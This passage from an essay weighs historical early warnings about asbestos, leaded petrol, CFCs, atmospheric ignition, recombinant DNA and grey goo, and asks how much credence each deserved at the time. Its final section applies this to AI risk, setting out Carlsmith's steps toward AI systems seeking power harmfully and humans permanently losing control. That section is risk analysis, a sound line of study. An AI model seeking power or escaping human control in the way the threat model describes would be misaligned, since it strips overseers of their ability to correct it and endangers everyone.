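Merewether's figures show how latency can hide harm from a study. If he had visited only a new factory, where nobody had worked for as long as four years, he would have found no asbestosis, although the same dust had scarred the lungs of two-thirds of the long-serving workers elsewhere. The chance of finding no cases would have been close to 100% whether or not asbestos was dangerous. The likelihood ratio would therefore have been about 1, and an accurate report of "no evidence of harm" would have provided no evidence of safety.

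The wait was even longer for cancer. Turner Brothers investigated three times in the Rochdale district and found no sign of lung cancer in asbestos workers, though the company doctor admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil". In 1953 the firm asked Richard Doll, an independent epidemiologist, to investigate. He found that workers exposed for twenty years or more had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, and he published this in 1955 although the directors tried to stop him.

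Mesothelioma was even harder to detect early. In South Africa, Wagner and his colleagues traced the histories of 47 people with this very rare cancer and found that all but two had been exposed to asbestos, some only by playing on waste dumps as children. At Thetford, a typical case from the first year of mining would have appeared in about 1919, so even an excellent study in 1906 would almost certainly have missed the disease.

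Healthy old workers also misled people, as Deane had warned. When David Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers pointed to the pensioners who came to the annual party after twenty or thirty years in the factory, but those whom asbestos had harmed were not there.

The most persistent reassurance, which Murray gave in 1906, was that conditions had improved. Gee and Greenberg call the resulting trap the "latency lacuna". Workers who fall ill today breathed in the dust twenty or more years ago, and the company can truthfully say there is less dust now. It takes another twenty years to find out whether today's level is safe, and by then the level has fallen again and the company can repeat the claim. In 1964 a study of workers from the regulated parts of the Rochdale factory concluded that the special hazards to life there had possibly "been completely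 eliminated".

The reassurance had some basis. In *Too little, too late?*, Bartrip (1998) defends the officials who wrote Britain's 1931 asbestos regulations. He notes that 18 people died of asbestosis in 1957, twice as many as in 1931, while imports had grown more than sevenfold, and concludes that deaths certainly fell relative to the size of the industry. But this comparison ignores the delay between exposure and death. The people who died in 1957 had mostly inhaled the dust decades earlier, when the industry was much smaller, so dividing their deaths by 1957 imports exaggerates the improvement. Ventilation probably did help, but these figures cannot show how much.

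### What a fair observer should have believed in 1906

Bartrip's main complaint is that the early warnings look impressive only in hindsight, when a historian lines them up. At the time they were a few sentences scattered through very long documents. In the chief inspector's report for 1899, asbestos took up less than six lines out of 536 pages. An 891-page book on dangerous trades, published in 1902, mentioned it once. As late as 1929 a chest specialist could find nothing about asbestos in the standard works on lung disease.

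This is a good reason not to judge harshly an inspector who had dozens of other hazards to worry about, but it is much less useful for judging how strong the evidence was for anyone who did put it together. The absence of asbestos from textbooks in 1906 is also poor evidence that it was safe, because they would have left it out even if it was deadly. Merewether gave several reasons why doctors had noticed the disease so late. The industry was new and small, the illness came on slowly and looked like tuberculosis, and sick workers left before an inspector could see them.

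The most interesting evidence is the report from Murray's patient that all nine of his workmates had died by about thirty. Even if each man's chance of dying by that age anyway was as high as one in ten, the chance that all nine would do so independently is one in a billion, so bad luck can be ruled out. Either the patient was wrong about the deaths, or the dust killed his workmates, or something else in the room did, such as tuberculosis, which spreads well in crowded workshops. The fifty French deaths are harder to interpret without knowing how many women worked there and for how long.

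Together with Deane's injured workers and the jagged particles, this should have made a fair observer perhaps 80% confident that heavy asbestos dust ruined people's lungs, but with hardly any opinion about how many people it would kill. Nobody had warned about cancer, and in 1906 nobody had much reason to. The early warnings were right that the dust was dangerous but greatly understated the harm. Around 2000, Gee and Greenberg estimated that asbestos would cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over the next few decades, mostly from mesothelioma.

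### Leaded petrol: from the refinery to the street

In the 1920s, engine "knock", a rattle caused by fuel burning too fast, kept manufacturers from building more efficient engines. In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in each gallon of petrol stopped the knock. According to Kovarik's *ETHYL* (2005), the company and its partners began selling leaded petrol in February 1923 without doing any safety research.

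In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger near the ground on busy streets and be a serious menace to public health. According to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, which draws on the service's files, an assistant surgeon general wanted experiments. The head of the division that would have done them objected that they might take a year, and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. Ordinary use might have exposed a fast poison by making people ill, but lead builds up in the body over years, so this was a very slow test on the whole public.

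Thomas Midgley, who ran the research at General Motors, replied to the Surgeon General that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect. He admitted that there was "no actual experimental data". His forecast was more precise than Clark's warning, and anyone could have tested it by sampling the air of a busy street once leaded petrol was common.

In late October 1924, five of the 49 men working at a Standard Oil tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey died, and 35 more suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Men had also died at two other plants, and New York City banned leaded petrol for more than three years. The day after the fifth death, the US Bureau of Mines released the results of animal experiments that found no danger to the public from exhaust. General Motors had paid for the experiments, and the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, had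 the right to approve the results. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that critics, including the dean of Harvard Medical School, thought the experiments used too few animals and exposed them too briefly.

The deaths proved that the concentrated liquid was deadly, but they were weak evidence about exhaust, because the victims had breathed far more lead than any pedestrian would. People who warned about exhaust in the street had to argue from what doctors already knew about lead.

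### The conference of May 1925

The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called all sides of the leaded petrol dispute together in Washington on 20 May 1925. According to the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), he opened by telling them that no federal law let his service control interstate sales of such a substance, even if it proved harmful.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, estimated how much lead people would breathe in from leaded exhaust on New York's streets. He knew how much carbon monoxide was in the street air, and he calculated that the exhaust would contain about 1.4 milligrams of lead for each litre of carbon monoxide. A man who breathes 4,000 to 5,000 litres of street air in ten hours takes in a little under half a litre of carbon monoxide and, on Henderson's estimate, would take in about half a milligram of lead. An authority he cited held that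 a full milligram every day would almost certainly cause distinct lead poisoning. Henderson allowed that the dose would be smaller if some of the lead stuck in the silencer.

Joseph Aub of Harvard estimated that if all American petrol contained the additive, cars would scatter 50,000 tons of lead over the country each year. He was not certain that this would poison anyone, but he thought someone should first prove that it would not. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, knew of no industry using lead that was entirely safe, even with medical supervision and a conscientious employer. "You may control conditions within a factory," she said, but she doubted that anyone could control them across the whole country, and she asked the chemists to find an alternative.

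Nobody on this side gave a date. Henderson came closest to a forecast, remarking that lead poisoning would come on "so insidiously" that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government realised the danger. (Needleman and Gee place this remark at the conference, but *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* dates it to a speech a month earlier.) Leaded petrol did spread quickly, and by the mid-1930s at least 70% of American petrol contained lead. But its spread was not evidence that Henderson was right about the poisoning, because harmless leaded petrol would also have spread everywhere without alarming the public.

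The doubters relied on experience so far. Emery Hayhurst, of Ohio's health department, said that 27 months of public use should have been enough to reveal some poisonings. Henry Vaughan, Detroit's health officer, had interviewed 170 men who had handled the fuel or the concentrated fluid for an average of eleven months. Nine had been ill at some point, but only one blamed the petrol, and he withdrew the claim when questioned further.

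Interviews like these could hardly have detected a slow poison, and Henderson thought that 999 ordinary doctors out of 1,000 would miss a mild case. The sample was also too small. If leaded petrol seriously poisoned 1.7% of such men in a year, a sample of 170 would still have a one-in-twenty chance of including no victims. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour organisation, counted about three-quarters of a million drivers, garage hands and filling-station workers in the country, so that rate would mean around 13,000 serious poisonings a year.

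Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that facts, not fears, should decide the matter. Robert Kehoe, an industry toxicologist, promised that distribution would stop "from that moment" if anyone showed an actual danger to the public. This put the whole burden of proof on the critics, at a time when no one outside the industry was funding much research.

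### The committee that warned about its own findings

The company had stopped sales earlier in the month, and the conference asked for a committee of experts to report by January. The committee's seven members had seven months for the work, and they studied 252 men in Ohio. Of these, 77 drove cars on leaded petrol and 57 worked in garages or filling stations that used it. Another 36 drivers and 21 garage workers used ordinary petrol, and 61 men worked in factories with a known lead-dust problem.

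Howell, Chesney and colleagues (1926), in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that proper regulations controlled the fuel. But they cautioned that they had examined few people for a short time, and that conditions might be very different if leaded petrol became widespread. Longer experience might show that even the slight storage of lead they had observed could lead to recognizable poisoning in susceptible people, or to "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". They asked for the investigation to continue under the Surgeon General, at public expense.

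That passage is itself a very good undated warning, because it names a condition and a mechanism and proposes a study that could show whether the warning is true. But the government never did the research, and people remembered the committee for its sentence about "no good grounds". In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered a competitor to stop criticising leaded petrol because, the Commission said, the fuel was "entirely safe".

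The committee also badly underestimated the public's exposure. One member, Reid Hunt, made what he called a very tentative estimate that traffic would add 0.02 micrograms of lead to each cubic metre of air. Kovarik explains that Hunt relied on a company test in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine, but lead can't keep building up there indefinitely. In 1977 Philadelphia's air contained 1.3 to 1.6 micrograms per cubic metre, around seventy times Hunt's figure.

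Henderson's estimate was off by about as much in the other direction. His figure of half a milligram a day implies roughly 110 micrograms per cubic metre. The comparison is rough, since he was describing streets full of traffic, but it was probably much too high. He had also told newspapers in 1924 that one faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause "gas poisoning and mania" among passers-by, which decades of leaded traffic never seem to have done. Anyone who judged him by that claim would have taken him for a crank. He was right about the harm mainly because lead damages children at far lower doses than anyone at the conference supposed.

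### Forty years of research by the industry

After 1926 nearly all the research on leaded petrol came from Kehoe's laboratory in Cincinnati, which Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont had set up with $130,000. Kehoe, who was also Ethyl's medical director, argued that lead in the body is natural, that the body can cope with it, that it does no harm below a certain threshold, and that the public's lead levels were far below that threshold.

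Kehoe's evidence for the first claim was that he found lead in everyone he tested. At the 1925 conference he had reported it in men from Columbus, Ohio, where he said nobody had ever sold leaded petrol. David Edsall of Harvard insisted there must be a technical error, since normal people hardly ever excreted lead. Kehoe later found lead in farmers outside Mexico City. His measurements may well have been sound, but they didn't support his conclusion, because if everybody carries some lead, there is no lead-free group to compare them with, and a harm everybody suffers will look normal.

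In the 1960s the geochemist Clair Patterson saw that the lead levels Kehoe called "normal" were typical but far from natural. He had been measuring lead in rocks to find the age of the Earth, and lead from the modern world kept contaminating his samples. He and his colleagues studied old ice and ancient remains, and estimated that people now carried some 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Kehoe reviewed Patterson's 1965 paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it.

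The phase-out began only partly for medical reasons. Lead ruins catalytic converters, and in 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit them to its cars. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) describe how they drafted the first American health-based limit, issued in December 1973, and stress how much it owed to independent scientists. Ethyl, by then under new owners, sued instead of withdrawing its product as Kehoe had promised, and lost on appeal in 1976.

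Some of the best evidence arrived only after that. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and his colleagues published a study of milk teeth from more than 2,000 children, in which the children with more lead in their teeth had lower IQs. The phase-out was an even better test of where the lead in people's blood came from. Between 1976 and 1980 the lead in American petrol halved, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. If most of that lead had been natural, as Kehoe believed, blood lead should hardly have fallen. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a review written after every country had stopped selling leaded petrol for cars, attributes lower intelligence and disordered behaviour in millions of children to leaded petrol.

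Much of this evidence could have come sooner. While New York banned leaded petrol and other cities did not, researchers could have compared lead levels in street dust and in residents between New York and the others. The measurements were difficult (Aub's group had needed several months to learn how to recover lead from bone), but the follow-up the committee wanted could have started in 1926 and produced results in the 1930s. The effect on IQ would have been much harder to find, because nobody was looking for a loss of a few points in children who seemed well.

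### What a fair observer should have believed in 1926

The committee's result was very weak evidence of safety. Suppose an observer thought there was a 50% chance that widespread use would eventually do serious harm. A short study of 252 men might have had a 95% chance of finding no clear poisoning if widespread use would not do serious harm, and still an 80% chance if it would, because the harm would be slow. The likelihood ratio is then 80/95, which should lower the observer's estimate from 50% to 46%. These numbers are invented, but it is hard to find reasonable ones that would justify "entirely safe". The lead the committee found in the men's bodies should have raised the estimate again slightly.

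The starting figure is harder to defend. Edsall pointed out that doctors had watched lead dust harm workers for over a century, so the open question was how great the hazard would be. But pedestrians would breathe far less lead than those workers did, and nobody knew what small doses did over a lifetime. Somewhat better than even odds of serious harm seems fair. Asbestos deserved higher odds in 1906 because Murray and the French inspector were describing harm to the same group of people who were in danger, while Henderson and Hamilton had to infer the risk to people on the street from harm to factory workers.

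### Chosen because they were right

Neither history can show how often such warnings prove true, because historians chose both cases knowing how they ended. Gee and Greenberg wrote their account for the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case studies on fourteen well-known hazards. The agency asked its contributors to find the dates of the early warnings. Anyone who starts from a proven hazard and looks for people who warned about it will find that they were right every time. Estimating a base rate requires starting from the warnings, for example by listing every danger that British factory inspectors mentioned in 1898 and counting how many turned out to be real.

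Hindsight also affects which of a person's warnings later writers quote. Writers on leaded petrol often quote Henderson's warning about insidious poisoning, but less often his warning about mania on Fifth Avenue. A reader in 1925 had both and couldn't know which would hold up.

A more basic difference from most warnings of an AI catastrophe is that Deane and Clark both started from a harm that had already happened. Deane had sick workers when she wrote, and even Clark's letter of 1922 mentioned several serious cases of lead poisoning from the early production of the additive. Both argued that the harm would reach more people or continue at lower doses. No AI takeover has happened yet, so people who warn of one have no victims to count. In that respect they are closer to the chemists who warned in 1974 that CFCs, the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, before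 anyone had observed the damage.

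## Warnings made from theory before any harm was seen

In 1974, chemists warned about CFCs after working out on paper, from other people's data, how the chemicals would cause harm. Anyone who warns about superhuman AI has to reason in much the same way, from how developers train AI and what a far more capable system would probably do. The CFC warning was right, but physicists also reasoned from theory when they worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the air, and that worry was groundless. It would be useful to know whether anyone could have told such warnings apart at the time.

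### From the spray can to the ozone layer

Like leaded petrol, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came from General Motors, and largely from Thomas Midgley, whose team turned them from a laboratory curiosity into an industrial product in the 1930s. CFCs react with almost nothing, so they didn't burn, explode or poison people as earlier refrigerants could. According to Schummer's *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (2020), manufacturers made more than 800,000 tonnes of the two main kinds in 1974.

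In 1971 the British scientist James Lovelock sailed towards Antarctica with a detector he had invented and found CFCs in the air all the way south. He wanted to use the gases to trace how air moves between the hemispheres. In a 1973 paper quoted in the Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved*, he wrote that their presence "constitutes no conceivable hazard".

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, read about Lovelock's results and suggested that his new colleague Mario Molina find out where CFCs end up. Neither man knew much about the atmosphere. They finished the work in about four months because other people had already published all the data they needed.

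Molina and Rowland argued that nothing in the lower atmosphere removes CFCs. Rain doesn't wash them out, the sea hardly absorbs them, and the sunlight that reaches the ground lacks the wavelengths that would break them up. The amount of CFCs in the air supported this, since it roughly matched all that industry had ever made. They calculated that the molecules would last 40 to 150 years, and that if production stayed constant, their concentration would rise to 10 to 30 times its level at the time.

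The only way out is up. CFCs drift slowly into the stratosphere, the layer between about 15 and 50 km where ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Up there, ultraviolet light of shorter wavelengths splits the molecules and frees chlorine atoms, which then attack the ozone:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule by taking one of its oxygen atoms, forming chlorine monoxide, ClO. The chlorine monoxide then loses that oxygen to a free oxygen atom, leaving a chlorine atom that can destroy another ozone molecule. Because this cycle repeats, a very small amount of chlorine can destroy a great deal of ozone.

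Molina and Rowland also had to show that nothing stops this cycle quickly. Chlorine sometimes reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride, which does not destroy ozone, but a fragment of water called hydroxyl can free the chlorine again. How often this happens depends on the amount of hydroxyl, which they admitted scientists knew only roughly.

Finally, they checked whether the quantities were large enough to matter. CFC production at the 1972 rate would eventually release about 50 million chlorine atoms a second above each square centimetre of the Earth. Other scientists had estimated that the same number of nitric oxide molecules, from a fleet of supersonic aircraft, would destroy 6% of the ozone, and chlorine destroys ozone more efficiently than nitric oxide does.

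Molina and Rowland's 1974 paper on CFCs and ozone was an undated warning. They gave no date or percentage for the ozone loss, and wrote only that "important consequences may result". But they did predict that, because CFCs take years to rise to the stratosphere, any loss would keep getting worse for some time after people noticed it, and would last for decades even if production fell. In a longer paper the next year, they estimated that about 1% of the ozone had already been lost, and that 15 to 20% would eventually be lost if emissions continued at the same rate.

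### What people could check, and what kept changing

Different researchers could test separate parts of this argument, using different equipment. Within a few years, research teams had confirmed that CFCs were building up in the lower atmosphere and had found both CFCs and chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere. The chlorine monoxide was especially good evidence. Chlorine turns into chlorine monoxide when it destroys ozone, so this finding was much more likely if Molina and Rowland were right than if they were wrong.

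People with reason to hope the warning was wrong could also test it. *Effect of Chlorofluorocarbons on the Atmosphere* (Block, Magid and Ward, 1985) describes a research programme that CFC makers set up in 1972, before anyone had warned about ozone. By June 1985 it had put $16.9 million into projects. DuPont, the main American manufacturer, ran one of six computer models compared in *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter by Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues in a 1985 international assessment. With CFCs released steadily at the 1980 rate and nothing else changing, the models gave an eventual ozone loss of roughly 5 to 9%.

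The size of the predicted loss was much less secure. A group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California repeated the same calculation almost every year, assuming that emissions stayed at the 1974 rate for ever, and its answers moved around a great deal:

| Year of calculation | 1975 | 1977 | 1979 | 1981 | 1984 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual loss of ozone | 14% | 7% | 19% | 5% | 4% | 7% |

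Estimates of ozone depletion by panels of the US National Academy of Sciences also varied widely. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that the academy had raised its estimate from 7.5% to 16.5% in three years, while a British government report questioned whether such estimates meant much. By 1984 the academy's estimate had fallen to 2 to 4%.

The theory's main estimate had fallen by three-quarters in two years, which was a fair reason for doubt, but Johnston and colleagues explain the change well. Chemists had remeasured several reactions involving hydroxyl, a molecule whose abundance Molina and Rowland had known only roughly, and the estimates rose and fell with the calculated amount of hydroxyl. Chemists' understanding of how chlorine destroys ozone had not changed. The same corrections turned the predicted effect of supersonic aircraft from a 10% loss of ozone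 in 1974 into a 4% gain in 1978 and a 7% loss in 1981, but the CFC prediction was always a loss.

That makes the CFC warning look stronger than the aircraft one, but not certain. One group ran its model 329 times, each time picking reaction rates at random from within their ranges of error. The average ozone loss was 6.2% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so a loss close to zero was quite plausible. When the group threw out runs that contradicted measurements of other gases, the remaining 125 had an average loss of 3.0% and a standard deviation of 2.2 points. A reasonable reader in early 1985 should have been fairly confident that CFCs alone would thin the ozone layer, but quite unsure whether the loss would be nearer 1% or 10%.

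### The hole that nobody predicted

Scientists at Halley, a British research station in Antarctica, had been measuring ozone for decades. By 1984, the ozone layer above them in spring was only about two-thirds as thick as it used to be, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) published the readings in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. They pointed out that recent models had suggested only small changes for at least the next decade, and that people had accepted these models as a guide to the whole globe even though they described the air at 30° north.

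The models left out reactions on the surfaces of particles. Molina and Rowland had acknowledged the same omission in 1974, writing that "essentially nothing is known" about these reactions. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds isolates the air over the continent, which gets cold enough for clouds of ice and nitric acid to form in the stratosphere. Most of the chlorine there is held in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which don't harm ozone. These two compounds react on the surface of the cloud particles and produce chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, visible light splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone for weeks before there is enough ultraviolet light to make more ozone. Loose oxygen atoms are scarce then, but chlorine monoxide molecules can release their chlorine without them by pairing up.

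Some people had come very close to this. The 1985 assessment listed the reaction between chlorine nitrate and hydrogen chloride among several that are very slow in a gas but quick on the walls of laboratory equipment, and called for definitive experiments. The CFC makers had even paid for a test of roughly the right reaction in the 1970s. According to Block and colleagues, the test found that the reaction went too slowly to matter in the stratosphere. But the experimenter had used walls coated with sulphuric acid, and the Antarctic clouds are mostly ice and nitric acid.

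The observations also gave little warning of the large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica for several years, because people were not expecting one. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, say that several Antarctic stations recorded a drop of about 20% in ozone in 1981 and that none of them published it that year. A NASA satellite also recorded the low values, but Schummer says that its operators seem to have taken them for errors.

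On 1 June 1985, a few weeks after the British paper came out, the CFC makers repeated their position that a consensus must rest on convincing measurements, "not theory alone", and that there was time to make those measurements without significant risk. Their request for measurements was reasonable, but they were wrong to assume that whatever the theory left out would make the problem smaller. A missing factor can make a problem smaller or larger, and people can seldom tell which until they identify it.

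### Restrictions before measurements

The United States had restricted CFCs well before this. At a press conference in September 1974, Rowland and Molina called for a ban on CFC sprays and said that even a 10% loss of ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the country. American regulators banned nonessential uses of CFCs in sprays in 1978, before anyone had measured any ozone loss. By then the ban cost rather little, because some companies had found they could sell CFC-free sprays by advertising against their competitors. Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, note that even those who accepted the science did not expect noticeable losses until the middle of the twenty-first century. The ban shows that officials thought the risk worth avoiding, but it isn't evidence that the risk was real.

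Analysis of readings from ground stations finally confirmed a global loss in 1988. At northern mid-latitudes, where most Europeans and Americans live, the layer thinned by about 2% per decade between 1970 and 1991. A factsheet from GDRC, an online research centre on development, gives later figures for the loss since 1979:

| Region | Loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| Northern mid-latitudes, winter and spring | 5.4% |
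| Northern mid-latitudes, summer and autumn | 2.8% |
| Southern mid-latitudes, all year | 5.0% |
| Tropics | No visible trend |
| Antarctica, each spring | More than 60% |

Molina and Rowland were right that CFCs would destroy ozone, but they expected the global loss to come faster than it did and did not foresee where it would be worst. Schummer attributes the overestimate partly to inaccurate published rates, especially for the formation of chlorine nitrate, which Molina and Rowland later corrected themselves. Experts in the mid-1980s made the opposite mistake and expected little change for years. Nobody can measure whether 15 to 20% was a good estimate of the eventual loss, because countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase CFCs out, and only simulations can describe the world without that agreement.

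The theory also predicts that the ozone layer will slowly recover as CFCs disappear from the air, and it seems to be recovering. WMO (2026), the United Nations' weather agency, ranks the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, the hole was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. A single mild year proves little, because the size of the hole also depends on the weather.

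### Setting fire to the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, at a meeting of physicists in Berkeley on how to build an atomic bomb, Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The heat from this fusion would make the neighbouring air fuse too, and the reaction would spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who was also at the meeting, soon did a calculation and concluded that this would not happen.

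Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a fuller version at Los Alamos as *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, dated August 1946, a year after the first three nuclear explosions. A nuclear fire can spread only if the burning air produces energy faster than it loses it. Nobody had good measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a rate close to the highest that physics could allow. They compared the energy this would release with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away. The losses were larger at every temperature, though by a factor of less than two at the worst one. Reaching that temperature would also have taken a far bigger bomb than anyone was planning, and further cooling effects would have helped put the fire out.

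This is an unusually good way to settle a frightening question, because the physicists didn't need to know the true reaction rate. They assumed one that made disaster as likely as possible, and their calculations still showed no disaster. They did not claim certainty, and called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment. The report was secret at first, so outsiders couldn't check it. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood published a more general analysis in an ordinary physics journal and concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could burn in this way under any circumstances. By then several countries had exploded hydrogen bombs, including one more than 3,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

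In 1954 the designers of the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The philosopher Toby Ord has drawn attention to this error. It is uncomfortable because the physicists who gave reassurance that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere belonged to the same small profession. Their reassurance deserves more trust than the Bravo estimate mainly because they had made worst-case assumptions, while the Bravo designers had been trying to predict the actual yield.

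### Bacteria with borrowed genes

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Other biologists asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread cancer, and he put the experiment off. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

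The following February, about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into detailed rules in 1976.

For the feared epidemic to happen, the bacteria had to get out of the laboratory, survive in people, keep the foreign genes and use them to cause disease. Almost all of this was guesswork in 1974, but biologists could test most of it fairly cheaply. Volunteers swallowed the usual laboratory strain, and it generally died out in their guts within days. In the most direct test, published in 1979, Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues put the genes of a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were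 far less infectious than the virus. The government began to relax its rules that year.

Uneventful years are good evidence here because laboratories ran a very large number of experiments during those years. If each of a million experiments had carried a one-in-100,000 chance of starting an epidemic, the chance of no epidemic would have been about 1 in 22,000. The precautions may partly explain the safety record, but laboratories continued to work safely after the rules became much looser.

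The fear of ordinary laboratory bacteria faded, but genetic engineering can still make an already dangerous germ more dangerous. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had added an immune-system gene to mousepox, hoping to make mice infertile, and that the virus then killed even many vaccinated mice. The experiments on *E. coli* would not have refuted a 1975 warning that "genetic engineering could cause a catastrophe", and nothing since has confirmed it, which is a good reason to prefer warnings that name the organism.

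### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecular machines that could assemble almost anything, including copies of themselves. If each machine copied itself every 1,000 seconds, one machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. With enough materials, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, though Drexler said the materials would run out first. He warned that such machines might escape and spread like pollen, turning living things into more machines. People called this "grey goo", and Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made it famous with an essay in *Wired* in 2000.

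Drexler's arithmetic was sound. A machine that doubled in number every 1,000 seconds would outweigh the Earth in two days if it kept going. All the doubt was about whether such a machine could work, since it would have to find energy and raw materials in the wild, take them apart and rebuild them without error. Nobody had built one or drawn up a full design, so there was nothing to test. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that machines could never place atoms so freely, because the atoms would stick to whatever was holding them. Drexler replied that his machines would not work that way, and they argued until 2003 without an experiment that could settle the question.

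In 2004 Drexler withdrew the most frightening part of his warning, that self-copying machines might escape and consume the countryside as "grey goo". He and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that molecular manufacturing doesn't need machines that move around and copy themselves. A desktop factory that depends on special supplies would be simpler and more efficient, and it couldn't escape. Somebody might still build grey goo on purpose, but it would be difficult and serve little purpose. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term.

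The accident scenario faded because its author stopped believing its assumption about what engineers would choose to build, not because any measurement had settled the question. It is still unknown whether anybody could deliberately make such a machine.

### What a reader could have noticed at the time

| Warning | Could people test the steps separately? | Could outsiders redo the work? | How much was guesswork? | What settled it |
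|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes, in laboratories and in the air | Yes, and manufacturers did | Little, apart from unknown reactions | Measurements of ozone |
| Burning atmosphere | Only partly | Not at first | Some, but it exaggerated the danger | A worst-case calculation |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, with bacteria, mice and volunteers | Yes | Nearly everything at first | Experiments |
| Grey goo | No | Only the arithmetic | Nearly everything | Drexler's second thoughts about accidents; deliberate misuse is unsettled |

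A testable warning can still be false. The fear about recombinant DNA turned out to be false, although biologists could test it about as well as chemists could test the warning about CFCs. Tests can make a warning more credible, and they made the CFC warning much more credible between 1974 and 1978.

Suppose a reader in 1974 thought it 90% likely that nothing in the lower atmosphere removes CFCs, 95% likely that they would then release chlorine in the stratosphere, and 90% likely that the chlorine would then destroy ozone in a repeating cycle. The reader also allowed a 40% chance that some unknown process would cancel the effect. Multiplying 0.90, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 gives a 46% chance that the warning is right. By 1978, measurements might have raised the reader's confidence in each of the three chemical steps to 99%. The chance of an unknown canceling process might have fallen to 30%, because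 scientists had looked for one without success. The warning would then be about 68% likely to be right, and most of the remaining doubt would be about whether such a process existed.

By contrast, someone who thought in 1986 that grey goo required four things, each with an even chance given the ones before, would have put its probability at about 6% and had little reason to change that figure ten years later. These numbers are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend on them. A theory-based warning deserves more trust when its author has set out the steps and they have survived other people's attempts to refute them. If nobody has been able to try, the reader has only a first impression to judge the warning by.

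Four famous cases are far too few to prove that this works as a rule. They may support, at most, a habit of asking which step has been tested least.

### The steps in an AI warning

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the steps of an AI warning unusually clearly in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), and attached a probability to each. Every figure assumes that the steps before it hold:

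| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070 people can build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform humans at important tasks | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that people will still want to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in harmful ways, on a large scale | 65% |
| This ends with people permanently losing control of nearly everything | 40% |
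| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. It is sensitive to small changes in the probability of each step, since six steps at 90% each would give 53% and six at 50% would give under 2%. Leaving out a necessary step also makes the figure too high, and counting only one of several routes to disaster makes it too low.

The case for treating an AI warning like the CFC warning is strongest in the first four rows. Anyone can try current AI systems and read about how much companies are spending to make them more capable. Progress since 2021 has made the first two rows look close to certain, and setting both to 100% raises Carlsmith's product to about 10%. Researchers can also train AI systems and look for unwanted goals or attempts to gain power, and AI companies, like the CFC makers, can repeat the experiments in the hope of a more reassuring result. The wide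 range of estimates of the overall risk is not a strong objection, because estimates of ozone loss also varied widely and the danger was real. The evidence from Antarctica arrived after the damage to the ozone layer had begun, and anyone who refuses to worry until AI has caused a catastrophe is waiting for the same kind of evidence.

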